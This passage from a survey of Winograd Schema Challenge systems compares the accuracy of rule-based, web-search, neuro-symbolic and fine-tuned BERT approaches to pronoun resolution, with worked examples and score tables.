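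But only some of the repairs would help with a whole class of sentences. Arckon misread "Harry knew much less than he did" because the axioms did not account for comparisons, and correcting that would help with every comparison. Adding a fact about onions helps only with onions, and explaining "under his wing" helps only with that idiom. Apart from the scolding passage, Dhondt describes nine wrong answers individually. Correcting all nine without breaking anything else would have raised the score to 38, or 63%, still below the 65% needed for the smallest prize and the 90% needed to reach the second round.

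Later tests also kept revealing new faults. In 2016 Dhondt entered Arckon in the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test for chatbots, where one question described a cat that tried to climb into a box "but got stuck because it was too big" and asked what was too big. Arckon's rule for this kind of problem was that if X is in Y, then Y is bigger. The word "but" should have reversed the rule, since the cat did not fit. However, "because" was closer to the pronoun and overrode "but", so Arckon answered that the box was bigger. Dhondt explained on Artificial Detective that the same weakness affected all his common sense rules.

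The following year's questions included a published schema that he had used for practice. In it, someone has filled a keyhole with chewing gum, and the speaker "couldn't get it out". According to Artificial Detective's *Turing test 2017 results* (2017), an axiom about containers and their contents correctly ruled out the keyhole, and the program took "it" to mean the gum. But the program ignored the word "out" when it looked for an answer, and ended its reply with "I don't know what you could get."

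Dhondt concluded that a system gives useful results only when every part works almost perfectly. In 2019 he still named ambiguity as the largest obstacle, and estimated that Arckon would misinterpret about 20% of what it read on Wikipedia. He had never thought it sensible to write axioms for everything, because the vocabulary would be too varied to manage. He wanted hand-written rules only for basic matters such as time, space and physics, and expected a program to learn the rest as knowledge, including the exceptions to its own axioms.

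## Matching sentences to knowledge as graphs: the Arizona State systems

Dhondt's axioms could only cover what he had thought of before the contest. Researchers at Arizona State University had already built a system that, like Wikisense, searches for knowledge only after it receives the question. *Towards Addressing the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Sharma, Vo and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system searches the web for a sentence that resembles the schema and uses it to work out what the pronoun refers to. The program compares the two sentences as graphs, networks of words joined by labelled links. In 2019 Arpit Sharma, the lead author, tested a newer version in stages and counted the questions it lost at each stage.

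### Why not Cyc or ConceptNet?

Sharma and colleagues did not take their knowledge from an existing collection. They thought that neither Cyc, a large store of facts and rules, nor ConceptNet, which Liu's team used for the contest, was comprehensive enough, and that a comprehensive collection might be too unwieldy to use.

The collections also held the wrong kind of knowledge. ConceptNet records how concepts relate to each other, for example that a person has a head. But to resolve "he" in the schema sentence "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak", a program needs a statement about who plays which part: if someone can't lift a thing because somebody is weak, then the weak one is the person trying to lift it. Sharma (2019) reports in the doctoral dissertation *Towards Understanding Natural Language* that none of the existing collections contained the knowledge the 2015 system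 used.

Sharma also tried to build a store of such statements in advance. A program searched 678,930 sentences of written American English for pairs of connected events that seemed to share a participant, such as one person bullying another and somebody rescuing the victim. It extracted 19,336 pieces of knowledge, or roughly one for every 35 sentences. Two computer science students each rated 543 of them. One student gave 60% the top rating, which meant the knowledge was clear and entirely plausible, and the other gave it to 66%. So a good part of the store was doubtful, and it might still lack the statement a particular schema needed. Searching separately for each question avoids this lack of coverage if the search engine covers enough text.

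### Turning the sentence into a graph

The system first parses the sentence about the man and his son with K-Parser, which the team wrote for this purpose. K-Parser takes the output of a standard grammar parser, which shows which words depend on which, and replaces the grammatical labels with labels for meaning. The subject of "lift" becomes its agent (the one who does the lifting), the object becomes the recipient, and "because" becomes a causal link.

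In the finished graph, the man is the agent of "lift" and the son is the recipient. The graph links "he" to "weak" as the person with that trait, and "weak" to "lift" as the cause of the failure. K-Parser also gives each word a class, so the graph records that the man, the son and "he" are all persons. The program uses the question "Who was so weak?" to identify which pronoun to resolve.

Sharma and colleagues compared K-Parser's graphs of schema sentences with graphs they had made by hand. The parser correctly identified 96% of the people and things and 92% of the events. It found and correctly labelled 89% of the links between an event and its participants, but only 79% of the links between events. The last figure is the most worrying, because many schemas depend on a link such as "because", and one missing link can stop the later steps.

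### Finding a second sentence and copying the answer

The program next builds a search query. It drops the words for people and things and joins the remaining important words with wildcards, which stand for any text. For this sentence the query matches text that contains "could not lift", "because" and "weak", in that order. The program makes more queries by replacing the verb with a synonym, such as "raise" for "lift". It sends the queries to Google and keeps the sentences that contain all the words of a query.

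One of the sentences it found was "She could not lift it because she is a weak girl." The program treats a pronoun that occurs twice in a sentence as referring to the same person both times, so the "she" who could not lift something is also the "she" who is weak.

K-Parser turns this sentence into a graph too, and a reasoning program matches the two graphs. "Lift" pairs with "lift" and "weak" with "weak", so the "she" who is weak pairs with the "he" who is weak. In the sentence from the web, the weak person is also the agent of "lift". The program therefore resolves "he" to the man, who is the agent of "lift" in the schema.

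The twin sentence has "he was so heavy", and the answer is the son. The query would then contain "heavy", and a useful result would be something like "I could not lift it because it was too heavy." The heavy thing here is what somebody failed to lift, so the same matching procedure would give the son. Changing the special word changes the evidence the program finds, which can reverse the answer.

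When several sentences from the web support different answers, the program chooses the answer with the most support. It gives no answer if it finds nothing suitable, which Sharma and colleagues regarded as an advantage because researchers could then try another source of knowledge on the question.

The designers also thought their method gave better reasons than Rahman and Ng's program, which counted search results. Their example was "Lions eat zebras because they are predators." A search for "lions are predators" gives good evidence that "they" means the lions. But if "hungry" replaces "predators", many results for "lions are hungry" prove little, since zebras can be hungry too. The program needs evidence connecting hunger with eating, and the graphs are meant to preserve that connection. However, Kocijan and colleagues point out that any method relying on a search engine may be impossible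 to reproduce, because its results depend so strongly on what the search returns.

### Forty-nine right answers

The published collection contained 282 sentences at the time. Sharma and colleagues picked out 71 that needed one of two kinds of knowledge. The first kind connects two actions, as when Sid explains a theory to Mark but "he" cannot convince "him". The second connects an action with a property, as when Pete envies Martin because "he" is very successful.

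The other 211 sentences needed a different form of knowledge. In one, the speaker cannot see the stage because of a pillar. According to Sharma and colleagues, a program would need the knowledge that a pillar is big, that something big between a person and the stage blocks the view, and that a person whose view is blocked cannot see the stage. No single sentence from the web is likely to state all of this.

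The system answered 53 of the 71 selected sentences and got 49 right. That is 92% of the answers it gave and 69% of the selected sentences, but only 17% of the whole collection. If it had guessed on the 229 sentences it did not answer, it would have scored about 58% on average.

All four wrong answers came from unsuitable sentences. In one schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education and "he" is very grateful. The program found a sentence in which someone says "I paid the price for my stupidity. How grateful I am". The person who pays there is also the person who is grateful, so the program matched "he" to Bob. The graphs did not distinguish the two senses of "paid" in this case.

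### Tests by other researchers

The designers had chosen sentences that suited their system, and it did much worse when others chose them. *A Distributed Solution for Winograd Schema Challenge* (Zhang and Song, 2018) reported the system's accuracy on a different selection of 92 sentences, which Kocijan and colleagues give as 50%, or chance level. A difference this large between two sets of this size would arise by luck less than one time in fifty, so the choice of sentences almost certainly mattered.

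The significance of the 50% score depends on how it treats the questions that the program could not answer. The designers' figure of 69% counts them as wrong. If the 50% does too, the program may still have been right more often than not when it gave an answer. If the 50% includes guesses on those questions, the program's knowledge gave it no advantage over guessing on every question.

In another test, reported in *WinoFlexi*, Isaak and Michael (2019) counted wrong answers separately from missing ones. They ran K-Parser on both halves of fifty randomly chosen published schemas. It got 38 of the 100 sentences right and 36 wrong, and reached no decision on 26. When it answered, it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. On 100 sentences from schemas that crowd workers had just written, it got 37 right and 37 wrong. Its score barely fell on the new questions, but it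 had little room to fall because it was already close to chance on the published ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2015 paper, in which only four of the system's 53 answers were wrong. The designers had selected sentences by hand, which may have kept the system away from ones that would have misled it. Only a quarter of the collection had a form the system was built for, yet in Isaak and Michael's test it answered three-quarters of the sentences.

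Another possibility is that Isaak and Michael tested a K-Parser option that resolves pronouns with a general-purpose program from Stanford University and uses no web search or matching. When they ran a Stanford program on the same published sentences, it got 37% right and 39% wrong, almost the same as K-Parser. The two programs' results differed more on the new sentences, so this is only weak evidence.

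### Where the 2019 system lost its questions

Sharma (2019), in *Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describes a new reasoning program and tests it on 291 schema sentences. In the first experiment, people did all the preparation by hand. Sharma then automated one part of the work at a time.

| Graphs | Knowledge | Solved | Success rate at this step |
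|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | Written by hand | 240 of 291 | 82.5% |
| Made by K-Parser | Written by hand | 200 of the 240 | 83.3% |
| Made by K-Parser | Extracted from web sentences | 120 of the 200 | 60.0% |

A question gets through the system only if all three steps succeed, which happens for 0.825 × 0.833 × 0.60, or 41%, of questions. A perfect parser would have raised the total only from 120 to about 144 if the search for knowledge still succeeded 60% of the time. A perfect search would have raised it to 200, or 69% of the collection. To reach the 90% that the 2016 contest required, each step would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time. Dhondt had reached a similar conclusion from Arckon's individual mistakes.

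In the first experiment, the program handled more sentences than two earlier programs that reasoned from hand-supplied knowledge, which had handled only 8 and 72. But Sharma wrote the knowledge for questions whose answers were already known. For the man and his son, the statement is that if person 1 cannot lift someone because person 2 is weak, then person 1 is the same as person 2. Anyone who writes this down has already resolved the pronoun. The experiment therefore shows that the program applies such statements correctly, not that it could solve 82% of new schemas.

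Even with hand-written knowledge, the program could not handle 51 of the sentences. Of these, 26 required several pieces of knowledge. In one, Mary tucks her daughter Anne into bed so that "she" can work. Sharma's dissertation lists the steps: someone tucked into bed may fall asleep, a sleeping daughter does not disturb her mother, and a mother whom nobody disturbs can work. The program accepts a piece of knowledge only if all of it matches the sentence, but each of these steps matches only in part.

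The other 25 required a comparison of two possibilities. To interpret the schema about shepherds and sheep that "ended up looking more like dogs", a program has to know that sheep are more likely than shepherds to look like dogs. In the dissertation, which counts 26 questions of this type, Sharma tried a separate method on them. The method replaces the pronoun with each candidate and uses a neural network to estimate which version better supports the more likely statement, here "sheep look like dogs". It got 17 right. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve, and the hand-written knowledge again revealed the answer.

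The program then failed on another 40 questions because K-Parser, which parsed the sentences automatically, put words in the wrong grammatical category or connected them wrongly. The necessary knowledge for these questions was available in plain English, but the program could not use it.

The largest loss, of 80 questions, came when the knowledge had to come from the web. Suitable sentences turned up for only 120 questions, which Sharma blamed on limited access to a search engine. Unlimited searches might have raised that number. But according to the dissertation, the queries and searches were done by hand, and a program only extracted the knowledge from the sentences. A person can adapt a query to the schema and pass over results like the sentence about paying for stupidity, which may be why none of the 120 answers was wrong.

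The results in Sharma's dissertation also give reason to doubt that search access explains the whole loss. Sharma sorted the 240 questions into ten types. The system solved 59 of the 68 questions in which one property leads to another, but only 61 of the other 172, including 17 of the 58 in which one action causes another. A limit on searches should have affected all the types about equally, unless Sharma searched for some of them first. Sharma attributes the low yield to the difficulty of extracting commonsense knowledge.

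By Sharma's count, failures to find the needed knowledge accounted for twice as many missed questions as parsing failures did. Parsing, a common explanation for the failure of such systems, is therefore only part of the reason. In their 2022 retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues mention only processing by K-Parser when they explain why the program's score fell below 50%.

If the system had guessed on the 171 questions it could not solve, it would have scored about 71% on average. A language model that Sharma cites also scored about 71% (193 of 273), with no training on such questions and no hand-written queries.

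### Why "frail" does not match "weak"

The 2019 program accepts a match only if every word in the graph of a piece of knowledge pairs with a word in the graph of the question, the links between the words are the same, and the words in each pair belong to the same class. The classes for nouns and pronouns are broad, so "man" can pair with "person 1". For verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the class is the word's dictionary form, so "lifting" can pair with "lifts", but "weak" can pair only with "weak".

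Suppose the program finds the statement that a person was too frail to lift someone. The question requires exactly this knowledge, but "frail" and "weak" belong to different classes, so the program finds no match and gives no answer.

Sharma made this restriction easy to relax. The program uses answer set programming, in which the programmer states conditions and a solver finds every combination that satisfies them. Sharma replaced one condition with three new ones, which let two words pair if they belong to the same class or appear on a list of synonyms. The program answers correctly when "weak" and "frail" are on the list. A further condition would let any two words pair if their similarity is above a set threshold.

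Someone still has to supply the list of synonyms, and it only helps when the two sentences differ by single words. "He lacked the strength" means much the same as "he was weak", but it uses a verb and a noun instead of an adjective. The two graphs have different shapes, so no list of synonyms will make them match.

A similarity threshold can also lead a program to confuse the special words in a schema, which are often closely related, like "big" and "small" in the trophy example. A program that treated them as interchangeable could use the same piece of knowledge for both twins, and would then get one of them wrong. A single threshold may not be both loose enough to accept a paraphrase and strict enough to tell the special words apart.

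Strict matching is a particular problem because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Few writers explain that weak people cannot lift heavy things, so a search may find only one or two usable sentences, and their wording may not match. Sharma's dissertation concludes that a system that first extracts knowledge and then filters it this strictly will probably face "severe difficulties".

### How much knowledge the councilmen need

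For Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, the dissertation proposes a single piece of knowledge, that fearing violence may cause a group to refuse a permit. This is enough to choose the councilmen when the special word is "feared". The version with "advocated" requires another piece of knowledge, for example that a group may refuse a permit to people who advocate violence.

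By contrast, Brandon Bennett, who worked with Hong on the sentences about thanking, concluded in a 2021 analysis of this one schema that resolving it takes detailed commonsense knowledge, a rich description of the kinds of things involved, and special methods of inference. Part of the difficulty is that readers rely on things the sentence never mentions. The permit is presumably for a demonstration, and the violence the councilmen fear would presumably happen there, but the sentence doesn't mention a demonstration. Bennett argued that readers assume these connections because they expect what they read to be coherent.

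The estimates differ because Sharma's line is enough to pick the right noun in one sentence, while Bennett describes what it would take to understand why the answer is right. If the councilmen closed the main square to the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, a reader would still choose the councilmen, but Sharma's line would not apply because nobody refuses a permit. A list of synonyms would not help, because closing a square is a different action. A program that represented the council's reasons could handle both sentences, but someone would have to write out what councils, permits and demonstrations are for.

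Dhondt's axioms were more general but often gave wrong answers. Sharma's statements gave no wrong answers in the 2019 experiments, but each of the 240 questions needed its own. Sharma found patterns among the statements, such as "a property may prevent an action", but these describe only the form of the knowledge. A program that has them still needs the specific fact that weakness prevents lifting.

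## Rules that search the web, and rules backed by a language model

Sharma's program answered only when the wording of a web sentence matched the question almost exactly. A looser standard lets a program use more of what it finds, but more of that material will be irrelevant or misleading. Emami, De La Cruz and colleagues (2018) accepted that risk in *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning*. Their system, built at McGill University and Microsoft Research in Montreal, collects many roughly similar sentences for each question and adds up the evidence for each candidate answer.

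Like Sharma and colleagues, they preferred searching the web to storing common sense in advance. They also doubted that a neural network of the time could learn enough common sense, because even billions of words of text would mention many everyday facts too rarely.

### From a schema to a search query

The program first divides a schema into two clauses, one with the candidates and the event that connects them, and the other with the pronoun. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak," it divides the sentence at "because". The program then uses a parser from Stanford University to pick out the main verb and any adjectives in each clause, along with longer phrases such as "couldn't lift". It adds synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

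Some of these terms are useless. In "The older students were bullying the younger ones, so we punished them," the first clause yields "bullying", "younger" and "older". The program measures how close each term is in meaning to the terms from the other clause and drops any that score too far below the best match. Only "bullying" and "punished" remain. Emami and colleagues chose the cut-off by testing the program on Rahman and Ng's student-written sentences, to avoid tuning it to the schemas.

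Each query searches for text that contains one term from each clause. It excludes results that contain the word "Winograd" or the first candidate, since these might repeat the schema. The program never searches for the candidates, so it cannot choose a noun just because that noun often appears near the special word, and swapping the two candidates does not harm its performance.

### Sorting and weighing the results

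The program takes the first two pages of results from Google and Bing and extracts sentences in which the search terms are within 70 characters of each other. Each sentence must refer to the same person or thing at least twice; otherwise it cannot show that one participant played both parts. Across all the schemas, only 3,097 of the 50,110 retrieved sentences (about 6%) met this requirement.

The program then sorts the remaining sentences by whether they support the agent, who does the action, or the patient, who is acted upon. In "She was so weak she couldn't lift", the weak person is the one who tries to lift, so the sentence supports the agent. In "He tried to call her but she wasn't available", the unavailable person is the one he calls, so the sentence supports the patient. The second sentence is easy to interpret because "she" cannot refer to the man. The method relies on the web containing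 sentences that describe the same kind of event as a schema but lack its ambiguity.

Each sentence gets two points if either search term is a phrase of several words, and one point if both are single words. It gets two more points if the terms appear in the same order as in the schema, or one more if the order is reversed. The program adds up the points for each role and chooses the candidate with the higher total.

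In the question about the man and his son, the agent got 97 points and the patient 72, so the program correctly chose the man. One of the sentences counted for the patient was "It hurts to lift my leg and its kind of weak", where the leg being lifted is weak. The program found this sentence because one of its queries contained "lift" without "couldn't".

### What 57.1% means

The best version found evidence for 199 of the 273 questions in WSC273 and answered 119 of them correctly. Its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 60%, and its recall (the share of all questions that it answered correctly) was 44%. Guessing on the other 74 questions would have added 37 correct answers on average, for a total of 156, or 57.1%.

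Kocijan and colleagues call this the first model to do better than chance on all of WSC273. The advantage is probably real, since random guessing would get at least 119 of 199 questions right only about one time in 300. But whether the model was first depends on the exact set of questions, since two years earlier Isaak and Michael's Wikisense would have averaged 64%, with guesses included, on a similar collection.

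Emami and colleagues preferred to compare systems by F1, which combines precision and recall, so that a system could not score well by answering only a few easy questions. Their system scored 0.51, against 0.30 for the 2015 Arizona State system. But a program that guesses on every question scores 0.50, so much of an F1 score can come from simply answering every question.

The two systems score about the same when guesses on unanswered questions are counted. The Arizona State system got 49 of its 53 answers right, and guessing on the rest brings it to about 58% overall. The newer system answered nearly four times as many questions without raising that figure. If it did as well as the older system on the same 53 questions, it got 70 of the other 146 right, which is no better than guessing. Nobody has published that comparison, but the totals suggest that wider searches brought in about as much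 misleading evidence as useful evidence.

### Better queries and better reading did not help

Emami and colleagues also tested whether the program's own processing limited its performance, by analysing every schema by hand and writing the search terms themselves. This version got 118 questions right, with the same precision of 60%. Hand-written search terms were therefore no better than automatic ones, at least once the program could use synonyms and drop irrelevant words. Without those two features, the program got only 77 right, mainly because it found evidence for far fewer questions.

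They then checked the program's labels for 876 web sentences it had retrieved for forty schemas. It had labelled 703 correctly. Of the 173 sentences it mislabelled, 110 supported neither candidate, often because they were incomplete or ungrammatical. Correcting every error changed none of the forty answers.

The program was wrong on about two-fifths of the questions it answered, so some of those forty answers were presumably wrong, and correct labels did not fix them. The remaining explanations are that the web sentences favoured the wrong candidate, or that adding up points was too crude a way to weigh them. Extracting information from the sentence does not seem to have been the main bottleneck here, although Kocijan and colleagues say it usually is.

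### Adding a language model's scores

Prakash, Sharma and colleagues at Arizona State University (2019) combined web searches with a language model in *Combining Knowledge Hunting and Neural Language Models to Solve the Winograd Schema*. They expected each method to make up for a weakness in the other. A language model can tell that a tree is more likely than a painting to stand to the right of a house. But given "The fish ate the worm. It was tasty," the models they examined linked "it" to the fish, because "fish" and "tasty" often appear together. A web search can help by finding a sentence such as "John ate a tasty apple," in which the tasty thing is what somebody eats.

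For Winograd's sentence about the councilmen, the program searches for "refused", "because" and "feared" in that order. It then tries variations, such as leaving out "because" or replacing "refuse" with "decline". It removes any passages that are nearly copies of a published schema, then keeps the ten most similar to the councilmen schema. One result was "He also refused to give his full name because he feared for his safety."

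The program works out who does what for each verb in this sentence, then matches participants to those with the same role in the schema. It does not translate the sentence into a graph or a logical formula. The councilmen refuse in the schema and "he" refuses in the web sentence, so the program pairs them. It also pairs "they" with "he", because both fear. Both pairings lead to the same man, which is evidence that "they" refers to the councilmen.

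The last step uses probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The language model supplies an initial value for each candidate. Under one rule, if a candidate and the pronoun correspond to similar participants in a web sentence, the pronoun refers to that candidate. If both correspondences have the value 1 and the similarity is 0.8, the formula for combining conditions gives 1 + 1 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.8. If the conclusion has a value of 0.5, the rule falls short by 0.3. The program looks for the values that minimize the total shortfall, weighted by the importance of each rule.

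Prakash and colleagues tried this with Trinh and Le's language models and with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They did not fine-tune any of these models on pronoun questions.

| Language model | Correct alone, of 273 | Correct with web searches | Schemas with both twins correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's models | 174 (63.7%) | 189 (69.2%) | 42, rising to 60 |
| BERT | 173 (63.4%) | 194 (71.1%) | 36, rising to 57 |

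On a slightly larger collection of 285 sentences, the version with BERT scored 70.2%, which is the figure that Kocijan and colleagues quote.

BERT answered every question, and the searches changed 31 of its answers, 26 for the better and five for the worse. Random changes would produce a split this favourable less than one time in a thousand. The web evidence therefore helped, although it changed only about one answer in nine.

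In one of the corrected cases, "The woman held the girl against her will," BERT scored the woman slightly higher, by 0.513 to 0.486. The search evidence gave the girl 0.966, so the program chose the girl. In the five new errors, BERT's two scores were also close and the search evidence again decided the answer, but the search had found something irrelevant. For "The man lifted the boy onto his shoulders," it returned a passage about a documentary that "lifts the lid" on the lives of female sports stars. The program could not recognise that "lift" had a different meaning there.

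### Rules first, BERT second

Hong and Bennett's system for sentences about thanking used a language model only when its hand-written rules produced no answer or conflicting answers. The model was a version of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on pronoun questions.

The rules work on graphs from K-Parser, some of which Hong and Bennett had to correct by hand. The rules assign each person a role, such as giver, receiver, helper or thanker, to work out who owes whom. A single principle, for example that someone who is owed something receives good in return, can then cover many kinds of favour, provided the rules can identify them as favours.

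Their two tests, in which the rules did much worse on new pairs, also show what BERT contributed.

| Test | Rules alone | BERT alone | Rules, then BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins of the sentences used to write the rules | 29 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Entirely new pairs | 15 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

On new pairs, the combination of rules and BERT got just one more question right than BERT alone. The combined score of 36, or 90%, is weaker evidence for joining the two methods than it looks, because it comes from the test in which the rules had an advantage.

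In the second test, the rules supplied 15 of the 32 correct answers, so BERT must have supplied the other 17. BERT alone got 31 right, so it would have got 14 (31 minus 17) right on the questions that the rules decided. The same subtraction for the first test gives 29 for the rules and 21 for BERT. The rules were much more reliable than BERT when Hong and Bennett had written them for a nearly identical sentence, and about equally reliable otherwise.

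Further training had the opposite effect on BERT. After Hong and Bennett fine-tuned it on the sentences they had used to write the rules, its score fell from 28 to 19 in the first test and barely changed in the second, from 31 to 30. They think BERT tends to repeat the answer it learned for a similar sentence, which is always wrong for a twin. A rule about owing can use the same similarity to reach the opposite, correct answer.

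Hong and Bennett's domain, thanking, makes up only 0.4% of WinoGrande, so covering the dataset would take more than 250 domains of that size, even if none overlapped. Hong and Bennett suggested that about a hundred domains might cover nearly all such questions, noting that "love" alone appears in 1,351 sentences. But even for thanking, the rules gave no clear answer to many new questions, so the language model would still have to answer many questions even if the list of domains were complete.

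### Language models that supply the missing facts

In more recent systems, a language model proposes the missing facts and a logic program draws the conclusions. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ARGOS. It answers true-or-false questions about short texts, and most of these questions do not test pronouns.

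In one ARGOS example, the statement to check is that an arctic fox's coat turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun. The text does not mention whether white surfaces absorb or reflect sunlight, so a logic solver, a program that checks what follows from a set of statements, cannot determine whether the statement is true. ARGOS gives the language model facts that the solver has already established and prompts it for what else follows from them. The model might return that a fox that turns white reflects the sun. ARGOS adds this suggestion if the model also rates it as common sense and relevant, and then runs the solver again. After a few rounds, the solver can prove that the statement is false. In each round, ARGOS also prompts the language model for the answer five times and accepts the majority answer if enough of the five match.

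On FOLIO, a set of logic questions from which people had removed some of the necessary connections, a solver without added facts scored 43%. Llama 3, a small language model from Meta with eight billion weights, scored 71% by majority vote over twenty attempts. ARGOS scored 81% with the same model. These tests left out questions that were mistranslated into logic. Including them lowered ARGOS's score by two points on FOLIO and by nine on QUAIL, a set of reading-comprehension questions with less orderly text.

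On FOLIO, missing facts were a much greater obstacle for the solver than faulty translation. This agrees with Emami and colleagues' finding that correcting the program's interpretation of web sentences made no difference. The importance of reasoning is harder to judge. Sharma's program reasoned well from hand-written knowledge, but that knowledge already contained the answers, and no later experiment changed only the reasoning while keeping the facts and parsing fixed.

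PACS, a second system from the same group, accounts for differences in people's commonsense beliefs. It builds several sets of assumptions, uses the solver to draw a conclusion from each, and takes a majority vote. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Disamb-QA, a dataset whose name suggests questions about ambiguous references. With the small Llama model, PACS scored 88%, compared with 81% for a majority vote of the model's own answers. With a Llama model of 70 billion weights, the scores were 93% and 92%, a difference well within the margin of error. ARGOS scored 83% with the larger model, which was worse than the language model alone.

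## BERT fine-tuned on pronoun questions

Prakash and colleagues found that BERT, without web searches or further training, answered 63.4% of the questions in WSC273 correctly. In May 2019 a team led from the University of Oxford reported 72.5% with BERT and no rules, searches or databases. The team had fine-tuned it on 2.4 million questions that a program made from Wikipedia and on about 1,300 that students had written.

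### Comparing two readings of a sentence

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, tried two ways of comparing the sentences that result from putting each candidate in place of the pronoun. One multiplies the probabilities of the words after the candidate, each estimated from all the words before it. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak," it compares "because the man was so weak" with "because the son was so weak". The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

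| Sentence ends | "was" | "so" | Last word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| because the man was so weak | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.00060 |
| because the son was so weak | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.00024 |
| because the man was so heavy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.00012 |
| because the son was so heavy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.00090 |

The program chooses the man for "weak" and the son for "heavy". "Was" and "so" are equally likely after either noun, so the answer depends only on whether the special word is "weak" or "heavy".

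Trinh and Le called this partial scoring because it leaves out the probability of the noun. They also tried full scoring, which includes it. Suppose the model gives "the son" a probability of 0.03 after "because" and "the man" 0.01. Multiplying the first two products by these probabilities gives 0.0000072 for the son and 0.0000060 for the man, so the program now wrongly chooses the son for "weak". Partial scoring generally did better on WSC273.

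Their best system combined fourteen models and scored 63.7%, partly because they chose some of the training text to suit the test. Ten models trained on general collections of text had scored 61.5%. Trinh and Le then ranked web documents by how many short word sequences they shared with the test questions and trained four more models on the top 0.1%. They did not use the answers, but a contest entrant could not have prepared this way for unseen questions.

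Trinh and Le thought their models had a good grasp of common sense, partly because the special word was one of the two words that most favoured the right candidate in 115 of 178 correctly answered questions. However, there are often few words to choose from. In the lifting sentence, only "was so weak" follows the pronoun, so two words picked at random would include "weak" two times in three.

GPT-2, a larger language model that OpenAI released in 2019, scored 70.7% with the same method and no fine-tuning, according to the 2020 review by Kocijan and colleagues.

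### Teaching BERT to prefer the right noun

In pretraining, about 15% of the words in a passage are hidden, and BERT learns to predict them from the remaining words on both sides of each gap. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) therefore replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to each candidate as the missing text. For a candidate of several words or word pieces, they inserted a blank for each and averaged their log probabilities.

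Fine-tuning adjusts BERT's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when the model does badly on a training question. For each question the loss is:

−log P(right) + α × max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + β)

P(right) and P(wrong) are the scores of the two candidates, turned back into probabilities. The first part falls as the right candidate becomes more probable. The rest is a penalty that disappears only when the right candidate is ahead by a margin, β. On the Wikipedia questions, the team set β to 0.2, so the right candidate has to be about 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one to avoid the penalty. They set α, the weight of the penalty, to 20.

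The lifting sentence is a test question, but it can illustrate the formula. Suppose BERT assigns a probability of 0.12 to the man and 0.15 to the son. The first part of the loss is 2.12 and the penalty is 20 × (0.22 + 0.2), or about 8.5, so the total loss is about 10.6. If training changes the probabilities to 0.18 for the man and 0.12 for the son, the penalty is zero and the loss falls to 1.7.

Without the penalty, training could reduce the loss by making both nouns more probable at the expense of all other words, and the son could remain the more probable of the two. The same team later reported that the two parts together worked better on their validation questions than either alone.

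The team needed many questions with known answers, so it generated them automatically from Wikipedia. A program looked for passages in which the same noun occurs twice, blanked out the second occurrence, and offered the other nouns in the passage as wrong answers. In one passage, Assia is pregnant at the time of Plath's suicide and has an abortion soon after ___'s death, and the model has to fill the blank with either Plath or Assia. The program produced about 130 million questions. The team kept a random 2.4 million and called them MaskedWiki.

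Nobody checked the MaskedWiki questions one by one. In a sample of 200, the team judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy and 8.5% impossible to answer, and the remaining 1% were errors. The questions also don't look much like pronoun problems. When the team later examined 100, only seven read naturally with a pronoun in the blank.

The other training set was DPR, the sentences that undergraduates had written for Rahman and Ng. It has 1,322 training sentences and 564 test sentences. The team removed six training sentences that also appear in WSC273 in much the same form. They trained the model on the rest for up to thirty passes and checked it on the DPR test sentences after each one. They kept the version that did best on those test sentences and did not use WSC273 to choose it.

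### Before and after

Kocijan and colleagues tested the same BERT model at each stage. The table also gives its scores on WNLI, a separate test of 146 true-or-false questions.

| Fine-tuning | WSC273, of 273 | WNLI, of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 169 (61.9%) | 96 (65.8%) |
| MaskedWiki only | 169 (61.9%) | 104 (71.2%) |
| DPR only | 195 (71.4%) | 105 (71.9%) |
| MaskedWiki, then DPR | 198 (72.5%) | 109 (74.7%) |

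On WSC273, nearly all the improvement came from DPR, the students' sentences, which alone added 26 correct answers. MaskedWiki's 2.4 million Wikipedia questions added none by themselves and three more when combined with DPR, which could easily be chance. The team left testing whether MaskedWiki's effect was statistically significant for later work.

The gain from DPR does not depend on one model or one team's choices. With DPR, a smaller version of BERT rose from 56.4% to 62.3%, and GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, rose from 55.3% to 67.4%. A second team, Ruan, Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuned BERT on DPR by a different method and raised its score from 52.0% to 68.1% (*Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2019).

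Fine-tuning also helped with questions that had no easy association. Earlier researchers had marked 37 sentences in WSC273 as associative because one candidate commonly goes with the rest of the sentence, as a roof goes with "repaired". Of the 29 correct answers that fine-tuning added in Kocijan and colleagues' final model, 28 were on the other 236 sentences. Ruan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning helped more with associative sentences, and accuracy on those did rise by more percentage points in their experiment, but 34 of their 44 additional correct answers were on the other sentences.

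A score of 72.5% is still far below the 92% or more that people get, and only five questions better than GPT-2 without fine-tuning.

### Questions from an unpublished collection

WNLI provides stronger evidence than WSC273 because its test questions were unpublished. It belongs to *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks, and turns each pronoun problem into a statement that a program must judge as following from the original sentence or not. For example, the program should judge that the "they feared violence" version of Winograd's sentence about the councilmen does not imply that the demonstrators feared violence.

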